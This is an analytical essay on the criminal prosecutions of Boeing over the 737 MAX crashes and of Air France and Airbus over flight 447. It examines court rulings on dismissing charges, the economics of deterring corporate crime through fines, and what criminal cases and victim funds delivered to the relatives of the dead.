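The Fifth Circuit considered when a judge may refuse prosecutors' request to dismiss charges in *United States v. Cowan* (1975). A Texas lawyer, Jake Jacobsen, had agreed to plead guilty in Washington and give evidence against others in exchange for prosecutors dropping separate charges against him in Texas. The Texas judge refused to dismiss those charges and appointed special prosecutors to pursue the case. The appeals court reversed him, holding that the government is presumed to be the best judge of whether to end a prosecution,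 and that a court should not interfere unless the dismissal is "clearly contrary to manifest public interest".

In *United States v. Hamm* (1981), the full Fifth Circuit interpreted those words by focusing on the prosecutors' motives rather than the judge's own view of the public interest. A judge should presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith unless there is a positive reason to think otherwise. Under this test, a judge could refuse a dismissal if the prosecutor had taken a bribe, but not merely because the prosecutor had made a poor bargain.

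The federal appeals court in Washington took a similarly narrow view of judges' power over DPAs in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016). Fokker Services, a Dutch aviation company, had disclosed that it broke American sanctions by supplying customers in countries including Iran. The trial judge rejected its DPA as too lenient. The appeals court overruled him because the executive decides whether to charge a company and with what. In its view, a judge's role in approving the delay in trial under the Speedy Trial Act did not include power over that decision. The court also thought the main purpose of Rule 48(a) was to protect defendants from prosecutors who repeatedly drop and refile charges.

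There is a principled reason to give judges more power over pleas than over dismissals. Judges who accept a plea convict the defendant and impose a sentence in the court's name, so they should be able to refuse a sentence they think is wrong. A dismissal involves no conviction or sentence, and if judges could insist on a trial, they would be deciding whom the government prosecutes.

The result is still perverse in a case like Boeing's, because the judge had much more power over the settlement that included a conviction, probation and a monitor than over the one that included none of them. Prosecutors who expect a judge to reject a plea as too weak can avoid that by offering the company an even weaker deal. The interpretation of Rule 48(a) in *Fokker Services* does not solve this problem, since it focuses on protecting defendants and Boeing wanted the dismissal.

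### The dismissal of November 2025

Some of the families objected to dismissing the charge in June 2025 and asked for a special prosecutor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Judge O'Connor heard from relatives in Fort Worth that September. He dismissed the charge on 6 November, though he agreed with much of what they had said. He called their objections "compelling", as their lawyer noted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025).

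Prosecutors had argued that the NPA guaranteed immediate benefits and avoided the "uncertainty and litigation risk" of a trial, according to ch-aviation. O'Connor disagreed, writing that the claim that a jury might acquit Boeing "lacks support" because the "government has a confession from Boeing", as quoted by FlightGlobal. He also thought the NPA disregarded the need for independent monitoring.

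He was largely right about the risk, because prosecutors could use Boeing's admission, an advantage they had lacked against Mark Forkner. But a conviction wasn't certain, because jurors might have wondered how a company could be guilty of a fraud for which nobody had gone to prison.

Prosecutors had a stronger argument that they would gain little from winning. By their calculation, a conviction would not have increased the fine, and the families would have had to prove their claims for restitution, with Boeing free to appeal. But a conviction would have let O'Connor put Boeing on probation with a monitor on terms he chose. It would also have given the families the public finding of guilt that many of them wanted. Whether those benefits were worth risking $444.5 million is a matter of judgment, and under *Cowan* the decision belonged to the government.

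O'Connor therefore applied a narrower test than whether the deal was a good one, and found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given "more than mere conclusory reasons". He could find this even though he had just rejected one of their main reasons as unsupported, because the test as he understood it allows for mistakes, and a prosecutor can honestly overestimate the chance of losing.

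Refusing to dismiss the charge would not have led to a trial, because prosecutors had promised in the NPA not to prosecute Boeing even if O'Connor refused. The families wanted a special prosecutor to take the case to trial instead, but the trial judge in *Cowan* had tried to appoint one and was reversed on appeal.

In hindsight, the families might have been better off if O'Connor had accepted the plea in 2024. Boeing would have been convicted and placed under a monitor, although O'Connor could not have directed the monitor. But he had good reasons to expect a stronger agreement. Prosecutors had told him that Boeing's controls were inadequate and that it should plead guilty, and improving the existing agreement was the obvious next step.

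### The appeals court's reasons

Yamat reported in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* that thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit to revive the case. One relative, Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, their three children and his mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, said there would be no "meaningful accountability without a trial". On 31 March 2026 three judges unanimously rejected each of the families' challenges.

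The families argued that prosecutors had negotiated the 2021 deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) in secret and that its flaws, including the way it calculated the penalty, had carried over into the non-prosecution agreement (NPA). The court held that this challenge was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. A DPA is a contract, and Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from it. They had reused the calculation because they thought it gave the highest fine available, not because the DPA required it. The court said that if the figures were wrong, the families should have challenged them as part of the NPA.

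This is correct as a matter of contract. The families had wanted Boeing to lose its protection from prosecution, and the breach ended that protection in May 2024. But the DPA still had one practical effect, because Boeing kept its credit for the penalty it had paid in 2021.

The families also claimed that prosecutors had violated their right to confer by misleading them in the video call of 16 May 2025. Prosecutors had offered to support the families' right to be heard before O'Connor decided on the dismissal, so the families expected them to wait for his decision before signing the NPA. Prosecutors signed it about two weeks after the call. The court found that they had never promised to wait. They had explained that an NPA would require them to ask for a dismissal, and had compared their views with those of the families, which is all that "confer" means.

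The ruling shows that the right to confer guarantees little, since prosecutors can listen to the victims and then do what they had planned. The prosecutors' offer to support the families before O'Connor was genuine, but it was worth much less once they had promised Boeing that they would not prosecute, whatever he decided. The court accepted that prosecutors might have been clearer about the timing, but did not think this made the call unfair.

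The families also complained that prosecutors had wrongly assured them that the charge could be refiled if Boeing broke the NPA. Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge, and the conspiracy had ended in 2018. But they had filed the original charge within that deadline, in January 2021, and it was still pending when Boeing signed the NPA. Boeing agreed that any charge still within the deadline on the day it signed could be brought later, so the court was right to find the assurance accurate.

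Finally, the families argued that dropping the charge was against the public interest. The court held that it had no jurisdiction to consider this argument. The CVRA lets victims go to an appeals court when a trial judge denies them a right under the statute, such as the right to confer, but it does not give them a general right to appeal the end of a prosecution. The families replied that a judge who applies the wrong test to a dismissal violates one of those rights, the right to be treated fairly. The court thought this reasoning would let victims appeal almost any dismissal.

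Its reading of the statute is reasonable, but it left no one both able and willing to appeal O'Connor's conclusion that *Cowan* required him to dismiss the charge, even if that conclusion was wrong. Only the prosecutors and Boeing were parties to the criminal case, and both had wanted the dismissal.

### First too early, then too late

The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, called the ruling a "cruel judicial bait-and-switch" in The Volokh Conspiracy. The Fifth Circuit had told the families that their 2023 challenge to the DPA was premature because O'Connor could still protect their rights later in the case. When they came back in 2026, the court said the DPA no longer mattered.

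Each ruling makes sense by itself, since nobody knew in 2023 how the case would end, and by 2026 there was no DPA left to set aside. But together they left the families almost no time in which a challenge could have succeeded. The first ruling came on 15 December 2023, and prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached the DPA five months later. No court ever provided a remedy for the 2021 violation of the families' rights.

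The 2023 ruling had also given the families reason to expect a larger part in the outcome. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the case, the court wrote that if prosecutors found a breach, the case would "proceed to trial or to Rule 11 guilty plea resolution". Either would have given the families that larger part. Prosecutors did find a breach, but the case ended in neither. The March 2026 opinion does not discuss the court's earlier prediction.

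The court also left open whether a judge can set aside a whole DPA or NPA that prosecutors negotiated in violation of the CVRA, the question that matters most for future victims. Judge Clement had argued in 2023 that her court's decision left judges free to do this with a DPA. The 2026 panel said it did not need to decide because the DPA was no longer in force and prosecutors had respected the families' rights in reaching the NPA.

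The families asked for a rehearing, including one before the full court. On 20 April 2026 the Fifth Circuit told the government to respond and held back its final order, which suggests that at least one judge took the request seriously. Prosecutors and Boeing both opposed the request (Chiem 2026, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*). On 22 May the court refused it and issued an amended opinion with the same result. The decision took formal effect on 18 June, and the Justice Department's page on the case, last updated on 24 July, lists no later developments.

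The non-prosecution agreement runs until at least 29 May 2027. If Boeing breaks it, prosecutors can bring the conspiracy charge again for up to a year after the term ends. Prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing has broken the agreement, as they did under the earlier deferred prosecution agreement.

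## What the penalties cost and whether they deter

Boeing's penalty under its two agreements was $487.2 million. The Paris appeals court fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, or $261,720 according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026), so Boeing's penalty was more than 1,800 times as large as either fine. Whether a fine deters a company depends on its size, but also on how likely punishment is, what the company gains by taking the risk, and what a crash would cost it even if nobody prosecuted.

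### Chance, cost and gain

Economists usually describe deterrence as a comparison. The threat of punishment deters a company if:

chance of punishment × full cost of punishment > gain from the offence

In Boeing's case prosecutors took the gain to be $243.6 million, the amount it saved on simulator training. Suppose that Boeing had expected a fine of $487.2 million if the authorities discovered the deception, and that the chance of this was either 50% or 10%:

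$487.2 million × 50% = $243.6 million

$487.2 million × 10% = $48.7 million

At 50% the company breaks even. At 10% it expects to come out about $195 million ahead, and only a punishment costing more than $2.4 billion would deter it. The result depends heavily on which costs the company counts:

| Cost of punishment | Amount | Expected cost at 50% | Expected cost at 10% | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
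|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the 2021 agreement | $243.6 million | $121.8 million | $24.4 million | 100% |
| Penalties in both agreements | $487.2 million | $243.6 million | $48.7 million | 50% |
| Both penalties and the $944.5 million for families | $1,431.7 million | $715.9 million | $143.2 million | 17% |

The real chance was probably well below 50%, because the deception might never have come to light if no aircraft had crashed. The gain may also have been larger than $243.6 million, since that figure leaves out any sales Boeing would have lost to its competitor.

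Between 2002 and 2005, French courts acquitted 26% of the companies prosecuted, about six times the rate for individuals, according to the French Ministry of Justice (2008).

The formula is harder to apply to negligence, because companies rarely decide to be negligent. They decide how much to spend on precautions, and the chance of punishment then includes the chance of a crash. Suppose an airline can save €20,000 by cancelling a training course, and that this raises the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 10,000. If half of such crashes led to a conviction and the maximum French fine, the expected fine would be:

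€225,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = €11.25

Now suppose the crash would also cost the airline €300 million in compensation, lost business and a destroyed aircraft:

€300 million × 1/10,000 = €30,000

The airline should therefore run the course, but the fine has almost no effect on that decision. Although these figures are invented, the fine would still be insignificant even if a crash were a hundred times more likely.

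The formula also treats the company as one person who weighs the gain against the risk. Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot, feared being blamed if the MAX needed more expensive training, but shareholders would pay most of any later fine. Coffee (2022) calls managers "the least deterred constituency", although they are best placed to change how a company behaves. A larger corporate fine may therefore do little unless the company also makes its decision-makers face consequences, for example by cutting their pay or putting their jobs at risk.

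### What limits a French fine

The French maximum is five times the €45,000 fine for an individual. The Cour de cassation (2018) applied the same multiplier to Valobois Construction, which had received two fines of €5,000 under the Labour Code. The court held that the rule in article 131-38 of the Penal Code is general, so it applies even if the law creating the offence does not mention companies.

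This maximum does not depend on the company's size or the number of people who died. For flight 447, it is about €987 per death for each company.

Airbus (2026) reported revenue of €73.42 billion for 2025. The corresponding figure for the Air France Group, in Air France-KLM's *Full Year 2025* (2026), is €20.24 billion. A year has 525,600 minutes, so Airbus earned the amount of its fine in:

€225,000 ÷ (€73.42 billion ÷ 525,600) = 1.6 minutes

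The fine looks smaller than it is when compared with revenue, because most revenue is spent on wages, fuel and parts. The table therefore also includes profit.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Fine in minutes of revenue | Profit in 2025 | Fine in minutes of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | €73.42 billion | 1.6 | €5.22 billion (net) | 23 |
| Air France Group | €20.24 billion | 5.8 | €1.36 billion (operating) | 87 |

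The fine is trivial for both companies, even measured against profit. Air France-KLM, the airline's parent group, will pay investors €7.5 million for missing an environmental target, which is 33 times the maximum fine for involuntary manslaughter. It had issued bonds that promised investors extra money if it did not cut the intensity of its greenhouse gas emissions by 10% between 2019 and 2025.

French courts can add other penalties to some fines. Under Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022), a company may have to pay to display or publish the judgment against it, though the cost cannot exceed the maximum fine. A display normally lasts no more than two months, the period the court imposed on Yemenia. The publicity may embarrass an airline in front of its passengers, which is perhaps a more serious threat than the fine.

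### What limits an American fine

Under American federal law, a company convicted of a felony can normally be fined up to $500,000, the amount SabreTech had to pay. But under section 3571(d) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2011), the limit can rise to twice what anyone gained from the offence or twice what other people lost, whichever is greater.

If prosecutors count only the gain, the maximum fine cannot deter an offence that has less than a 50% chance of punishment, however large the gain. The loss can be a much better basis. Boeing's 2021 agreement put the compensation due to airlines for the grounding at $1.77 billion. If a court had accepted that sum as the loss caused by the conspiracy, the maximum would have been:

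$1.77 billion × 2 = $3.54 billion

At a 10% chance of punishment, the expected fine based on the loss would have been $354 million, more than Boeing saved on training. Such a fine could therefore have passed the deterrence test that a fine based on the gain failed.

Prosecutors would have had to show that the conspiracy caused the airlines' loss, which was awkward because they had argued in court that the conspiracy did not cause the crashes. In *Southern Union Company v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court also held that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine, unless the defendant admits it. A judge does not have to use the flexible limit if calculating it would "unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process", as the US Department of Justice (2024) quotes in its manual on tax prosecutions.

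These difficulties can be overcome in a negotiated settlement, where a company can agree to a figure for the loss. The statute still counts only financial losses, so a death raises the maximum only through its financial consequences, such as the family's lost income.

### Exclusion from government contracts

For a company that sells to governments, losing that business could cost more than any fine. In the United States, an agency can debar a company (exclude it from government contracts), normally for up to three years, if it is convicted of fraud or another offence that casts serious doubt on its honesty. Debarment is meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so officials can decide against it if the company has reformed. They can also debar a company that has not been convicted if the evidence of misconduct is strong enough.

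In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space businesses from new government contracts because the company had obtained a competitor's confidential documents. The suspension lasted until March 2005, and the related criminal investigation ended in a non-prosecution agreement in 2006.

A conviction over the MAX would have made it easier to justify excluding Boeing from government contracts again, and avoiding that risk was one benefit of the 2025 agreement. But the government might well not have excluded Boeing, because few other companies can build or maintain large military aircraft. A company the government cannot replace has less reason to fear exclusion than a small supplier, even though it has more contracts to lose.

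A French court can bar a company from contracts with the state, local authorities and the businesses they control, but only for offences for which the law provides that penalty. The reported sentences of Yemenia, Swiftair, Air France and Airbus did not include this ban.

### Damages, insurance and reputation

Civil damages are often far larger than criminal fines. By July 2000, SabreTech's insurer had paid $151 million to settle claims from the families, about 300 times the final criminal fine. The Cato Institute argues that, for companies in general, civil liability is more frequent than criminal liability and often larger.

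An insurer may pay most of the damages, which weakens their deterrent effect on the company that caused the harm. Some of that effect returns if the insurer raises premiums after an accident or charges more to companies with poor safety procedures. Criminal fines are usually uninsurable, so the company must pay them itself. A company with few assets can still avoid paying much of the damages or fines, as SabreTech's case illustrates.

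Customers and investors may impose a further cost. In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), the economists Karpoff and Lott studied share prices around the time allegations or charges of corporate fraud became public. They compared the fall in a company's value with the fines and damages it had to pay, and treated the rest, which was most of the loss, as harm to its reputation.

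The size of that loss probably depends on who the victims are. Customers may leave a company that has cheated them, but they don't have the same reason to leave one that has harmed other people. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies lost about as much in share value as they faced in legal penalties, leaving little sign of reputational damage. Boeing deceived a regulator, but the deception also affected its customers, because the airlines had bought an aircraft without knowing how part of it worked.

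The evidence that passengers avoid unsafe airlines is fairly weak. Borenstein and Zimmerman's *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) found that the share value of US airlines fell by about 1% on average after a fatal accident, much less than the accident's total cost to society. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and there was only weak evidence that they reacted afterwards.

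In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's share price fell significantly after crashes that were its fault, but not after other crashes. They found that higher insurance premiums explained part of the fall, and attributed the rest to damage to the airline's brand. This suggests that a finding of fault can itself be a penalty. A safety investigation may establish fault years before a criminal trial, so investors may learn little from a conviction.

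These studies use old data, and share prices reflect only what investors expect, so price changes miss any loss investors had already allowed for. Still, the two crash studies suggest that accidents reduce airlines' market value, but by less than the harm done, which leaves a role for damages, regulation and criminal penalties.

### What the MAX crashes would have cost anyway

Most of Boeing's losses did not depend on the criminal case. In January 2020, a year before prosecutors filed the charge, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, including compensation for airlines and the extra cost of building aircraft more slowly.

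| Cost to Boeing | Would it have arisen without a charge? |
|---|---|
| Grounding and slower production | Yes, because regulators grounded the aircraft |
| Compensation for airlines | Yes, at least mostly, under contracts and commercial settlements |
| Lost and cancelled orders | Yes, at least mostly |
| Higher insurance costs | Yes, because of the crashes and the civil claims |
| Damages for the families | Yes, through civil claims, though the two agreements may have increased the total |
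| Criminal penalties of $487.2 million | No |
| At least $455 million for compliance, quality and safety | Partly, because Boeing would have spent some of it anyway |
| Risk of exclusion from government contracts | Partly, because an agency can act without a conviction |

The criminal penalties amounted to less than 3% of the estimated cost of the grounding. This comparison creates a problem for anyone who thinks that a larger fine would have prevented the deception. If Boeing had seen even a 1.4% chance that poor training would lead to an $18 billion loss, the expected cost would already have exceeded what it saved on simulators:

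$18 billion × 1.4% = $252 million

Boeing already had a strong financial reason to be honest about MCAS. Either nobody with the relevant information saw the danger, or those who did had other priorities. A larger penalty would not help in the first case, and might not help in the second unless it affected those people personally.

A criminal penalty may still matter when the market fails to react, for example if a company hides a defect and nobody is hurt. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, the New York University law professor Jennifer Arlen says most economists would see no difference between a criminal fine and a civil one. She thinks criminal liability is still necessary because companies can influence politicians to weaken the agencies that impose civil penalties. Her argument is reasonable, but the Boeing case shows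 that prosecutors' policy can also change with an administration.

### When liability discourages a company from looking

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, also identified a way that punishing companies can make crime harder to detect. Arlen considered strict liability, such as respondeat superior, where a company's efforts to prevent a crime are no defence.

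Under this rule, an internal audit deters some offences by employees, but it also produces evidence of those that still occur, which makes punishment more likely. If the second effect is stronger, the company is better off without the audit.

Suppose employees of a repair firm break a safety rule ten times a year, the authorities discover 10% of the breaches, and each one they discover costs the firm $1 million. An audit would reduce the breaches to eight a year, but its records would lead the authorities to discover 30% of them.

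Without the audit: 10 × 10% × $1 million = $1 million

With the audit: 8 × 30% × $1 million = $2.4 million

The audit prevents two breaches but raises the firm's expected penalties by $1.4 million, not counting the auditors' fees. Increasing the fine alone makes the problem worse. If each breach costs $2 million, the audit adds $2.8 million to expected penalties.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997) examined how to design corporate liability so that companies have a reason to police their own staff. The remedy is to make the penalty depend on what the company did about the offence. If the repair firm pays only $300,000 per breach because it audits its work and reports what it finds, its expected penalties fall to:

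8 × 30% × $300,000 = $720,000

The audit is now worthwhile if it costs less than $280,000. A legislature could get a similar result by keeping the penalty at $1 million for firms that look and report and raising it to $3 million for those that don't. The firm would then expect to pay $2.4 million with the audit and $3 million without it. The incentive to audit depends on the difference between the two penalties. An advantage of raising the higher one is that a careful firm still pays substantially for the harm its employees cause.

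This reasoning has influenced American practice. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen says strict liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate". Prosecutors often need a company's evidence to convict the individuals responsible, and she considers significant punishment of individuals essential to deterrence. In the same publication's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, she favours deferred and non-prosecution agreements to reward companies for policing themselves.

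Under a policy revised in May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division will not prosecute a company that promptly reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its profits from the offence.

Leniency for companies that disclose misconduct works only if companies that hide it expect a much worse outcome. Boeing's settlements are a poor example of this. Boeing did not report the deception itself and did not cooperate at first, yet it received a deferred prosecution agreement, and it avoided a conviction even after breaking that agreement. Other companies could conclude that they can bear the consequences of failing to report.

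Arlen's problem is smaller under the French offence of involuntary manslaughter, because a company that takes proper care is not guilty. But the flight 447 ruling could still discourage airlines from collecting safety reports. The appeals court criticised Air France for making poor use of its crews' reports of earlier incidents, and an airline that collected fewer reports would leave less evidence of what it knew. A court could find that negligent too, but missing reports would be harder to notice than recorded warnings. Companies need some assurance that collecting and acting on reports will protect them.

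### What studies of deterrence have found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) remains the most comprehensive review of the evidence. It drew on a 2012 search of 41 databases and other sources, and included 106 studies, according to the Office of Justice Programs' abstract. The review covered studies of official records, laboratory experiments, and surveys in which managers responded to hypothetical cases.

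Simpson and colleagues converted the results of different studies into effect sizes, which put them on common scales. A positive number means less offending. The table gives the average effect sizes for studies of whole companies. Correlations run from −1 to 1, while group comparisons measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so the two can't be compared directly.

| Measure | Type of study | Number of effect sizes | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
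|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Correlation at one point in time | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punishment | Group comparison at one point in time | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punishment | Correlation over time | 2 | −0.053 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation at one point in time | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Group comparison at one point in time | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
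| Several measures together | Correlation at one point in time | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

All three intervals for punishment include zero, so the studies do not establish whether punishment alone reduces offending by companies. The interval for the five group comparisons is wide enough to include either a large reduction or a large increase in offending.

Combining several measures produced a small but statistically significant effect. The correlation of 0.114 means that differences in enforcement account for about 1.3% of the variation in offending (0.114² = 0.013). For regulatory policy, one group of studies found a large benefit and the other a slight harm. The review's conclusion leaves out this benefit, because it describes none of the company-level results for regulatory policy as significant.

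Simpson and colleagues found that the better studies tended to show less deterrence. Where they could compare designs, effects were stronger in studies that were not experiments and in those that did not control for other explanations. For instance, a company may improve after a prosecution because the publicity damaged its reputation rather than because of the fine. They called their overall findings "inconclusive".

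Very little of this evidence concerns dangerous products. Of the review's effect sizes, about 160 in total, 47.8% concerned environmental offences and 30.2% financial offences, compared with 6.9% for workplace safety and 0.6%, or one result, for consumer safety. The review also excluded studies not written in English, which limits what it can show about France.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations of measures again had a more reliable effect. A commentary on the analysis, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, emphasises inspections because they make detection more likely. In the deterrence formula, raising the chance of punishment from 5% to 10% increases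 the expected cost as much as doubling the fine. An inspector may also find the problem before anyone is hurt.

Evidence on repeat offending is hard to interpret. In September 2022, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that repeat offenders accounted for 10% to 20% of large corporate criminal settlements. That is the share of settlements that involved a company with a record, not the share of companies that offended again after settling. Large companies also have more employees who might commit a crime, and prosecutors may watch a company more closely after its first case.

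To find out whether DPAs deter, researchers would need to compare companies that received one with similar companies that were convicted or never charged. This is difficult because prosecutors choose which companies receive a DPA. If they choose companies that have already reformed, those companies may behave better later even if the agreement had no effect. Boeing's record is discouraging, though it is only one case. The company signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2006, its employees began the MCAS conspiracy ten years later, and prosecutors found that it had broken the DPA it signed over that conspiracy.

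### Why five prosecutions cannot show fewer crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether punishing one company made it safer. Suppose an airline averages one fatal crash every ten years, which is far worse than a modern major airline's record, and a conviction halves that rate. The chance of a decade without a fatal crash would rise from 37% to 61%. A decade without one would be weak evidence that the conviction had worked, because it could easily have happened anyway. Researchers would need even longer to detect an effect at a safer airline.

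The six companies' cases also differed. SabreTech had closed before prosecutors charged it, Continental won its appeal, and Boeing avoided a conviction. The judgments against Air France, Airbus and Swiftair date from 2026, too recently to have affected crash rates. Researchers would also need to compare these companies with similar ones that were not prosecuted, since flying has become safer for many other reasons.

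Many of the known improvements came before the criminal cases ended. The US government banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft in December 1996, two and a half years before the SabreTech indictment. Regulators had approved changes to MCAS and pilot training before prosecutors charged Boeing. Khaleej Times reports that the flight 447 crash led to changes in training. The convictions came 17 years after the crash. The prospect of prosecution may have encouraged some of these changes, but safety investigators and regulators were demanding improvements at the same time.

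A better study would follow many companies before and after a change in the law, such as England's new rule on senior managers, and compare them with companies elsewhere. It could count failed inspections, overdue maintenance or missed training sessions, which are much more common than crashes. Voluntary incident reports would be less reliable, because a fall in reports after a conviction could mean either that the airline had become safer or that its staff had become more afraid to report.

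## What prosecutions deliver to victims and the public

A prosecution may be worth bringing for the people a crash affected, even if it does nothing to prevent another. Relatives of the dead often say they want accountability, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Accountability has at least six parts that can be checked against the record of a case: a public account of what happened, an admission by the company, a finding of guilt, a chance for relatives to be heard, money for them, and a requirement that the company change.

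### Five cases compared

The money column counts only what the criminal case produced for victims, so it leaves out separate civil claims and insurance settlements.

| Company | Public account | Admission | Finding of guilt | Hearing for relatives | Money for victims | Duty to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SabreTech | Partly: a trial, mainly about cargo rules | Partly: "errors and omissions", but no crime | Yes, for failing to train staff | Partly: a relative spoke at the state plea hearing | None after the appeal | In name only: probation for a closed firm |
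| Continental | Yes: two trials | No | No, cleared on appeal | Yes, as civil parties | About €187,000 for ten people in the 2010 judgment | None reported |
| Air France and Airbus | Yes: two trials | No | Yes, but under appeal | Yes, as civil parties | Civil liability, but no sum reported | None reported |
| Swiftair | Yes: one trial | No | Yes, but open to appeal | Yes, as civil parties | About €300,000, for associations | None reported |
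| Boeing | Partly: an agreed statement, mainly about two employees | Yes | No | Partly: relatives spoke in court, but never at a trial | $944.5 million | Yes, until at least May 2027 |

Boeing admitted a crime but was not convicted of it, whereas French courts convicted Air France and Airbus, which have not admitted guilt. Airbus's lawyer, Simon Ndiaye, said the ruling had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety", ETV Bharat reported.

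Boeing made its admission in a contract, as one of the terms for avoiding a conviction. The admission has some value for the families because Boeing may not contradict it, even in other lawsuits. But companies negotiate what they admit, and Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA without admitting that the deception had killed anyone. SabreTech went further in one way by acknowledging that its errors had contributed to the crash.

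The French trials produced a fuller public account. French judges have to give reasons for their decisions. An American jury normally gives none, so even a Boeing trial might have ended in a verdict without reasons. The public would still have heard the witnesses, and Boeing's lawyers would have had to respond to their testimony.

Only Boeing has to change how it works, because the reported French sentences consist of fines, damages and costs, and do not mention training or incident reports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing's non-prosecution agreement also requires its directors to meet the families within six months of the dismissal to discuss the company's conduct and its effect on them. This gives relatives access to the people in charge, but the directors do not have to answer questions under oath.

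### The two victim funds

Boeing's agreements of 2021 and 2025 each created a fund for the heirs and relatives of the 346 people who died. Divided equally, the funds come to:

$500 million ÷ 346 = about $1.45 million

$444.5 million ÷ 346 = about $1.28 million

$944.5 million ÷ 346 = about $2.73 million

The $2.73 million figure therefore covers both funds. The Citizen, a Tanzanian newspaper, attributed it to the second fund alone and added $1.45 million from the first, for a total of about $4.18 million per family. This cannot be right, because paying $2.73 million for each victim would take about $945 million, more than twice what the second fund contains. AVweb correctly treats the funds as separate. Payments from the second began in late August 2026, according to a law firm that represents 93 of the families.

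The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) explains how prosecutors set the size of the second fund. They asked the families for information about their losses and had experts in personal economic loss analyse it. The experts did not consider what Boeing had already paid. Each victim's estate receives the same share, so a family does not have to argue over how much its relative would have earned.

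### What a civil jury awarded one family

In May 2026 a federal jury in Chicago awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24 when she died in the Ethiopian crash on her way to her first major assignment for a health charity. Yamat's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (2026) breaks the award into $21 million for what she suffered on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief.

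That is about 18 times the average from the two criminal funds, but the sums measure different things. The experts who helped set the second fund looked at economic loss, and none of the jury's award was for lost earnings. The award is also unusual, because Boeing settled most claims confidentially and the two other juries that reached verdicts over the Ethiopian crash awarded less. One gave $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant, in November 2025. The other gave $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations engineer, in August 2026. With interest, the Ryan judgment will come to $38 million, according to *Latest Cases*, a page by the family's lawyers, Podhurst Orseck.

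Families from some countries may have had less choice about settling. Samya Stumo's mother, Nadia Milleron, said in an interview published in French translation by Fraternité that some families had settled because their countries had low limits on damages for a death.

### Why the jury did not examine Boeing's conduct

In a claim like the Stumo family's, relatives normally have to prove that the company was at fault, that its fault caused the death, and how much they lost. Boeing accepted responsibility for the crash, so only the amount of the loss was left to decide. Evidence about who designed MCAS, or who decided to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash, would not help a jury value a family's grief.

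Milleron thought this had protected Boeing. She said the trial focused on her family instead of the company, with questions about how much time they had spent with Samya, and that she still does not know who decided to keep the MAX in service. She also said Boeing asked the court to set aside the verdict right after the jury gave it.

Punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, so a claim for them could have brought Boeing's conduct into the trial. The court dismissed the family's punitive claims. The family's lawyers said they would appeal so they could pursue Boeing's executives and suppliers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026).

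Naoise Connolly Ryan, Mick Ryan's widow, was more positive about the same kind of admission. After hearing Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom, she said "it is on the record at last" (Echo Live, *Naoise Connolly Ryan feels 'vindicated' following €25m Boeing payout over husband's death*). She added that she would never have brought the civil case if the criminal courts had delivered justice.

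By accepting civil liability, Boeing spared the families the work and risk of proving fault. That acceptance covers the crash itself, which the criminal admission does not, but Boeing did not explain in it how the crash came about. A company can therefore accept civil liability and still keep its internal decisions out of court, which would be harder in a criminal trial.

### What the relatives wanted

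In May 2025, before signing the non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors reported that relatives of more than 110 of the dead supported it, supported a settlement in general or did not oppose one. Lawyers for 49 victims' families said 47 of the families gave "reluctant approval" because the agreement offered finality, certainty and some restitution. One man wrote that "the grief resurfaces every time this case is discussed in court". Another family thought a settlement was best for them spiritually and emotionally.

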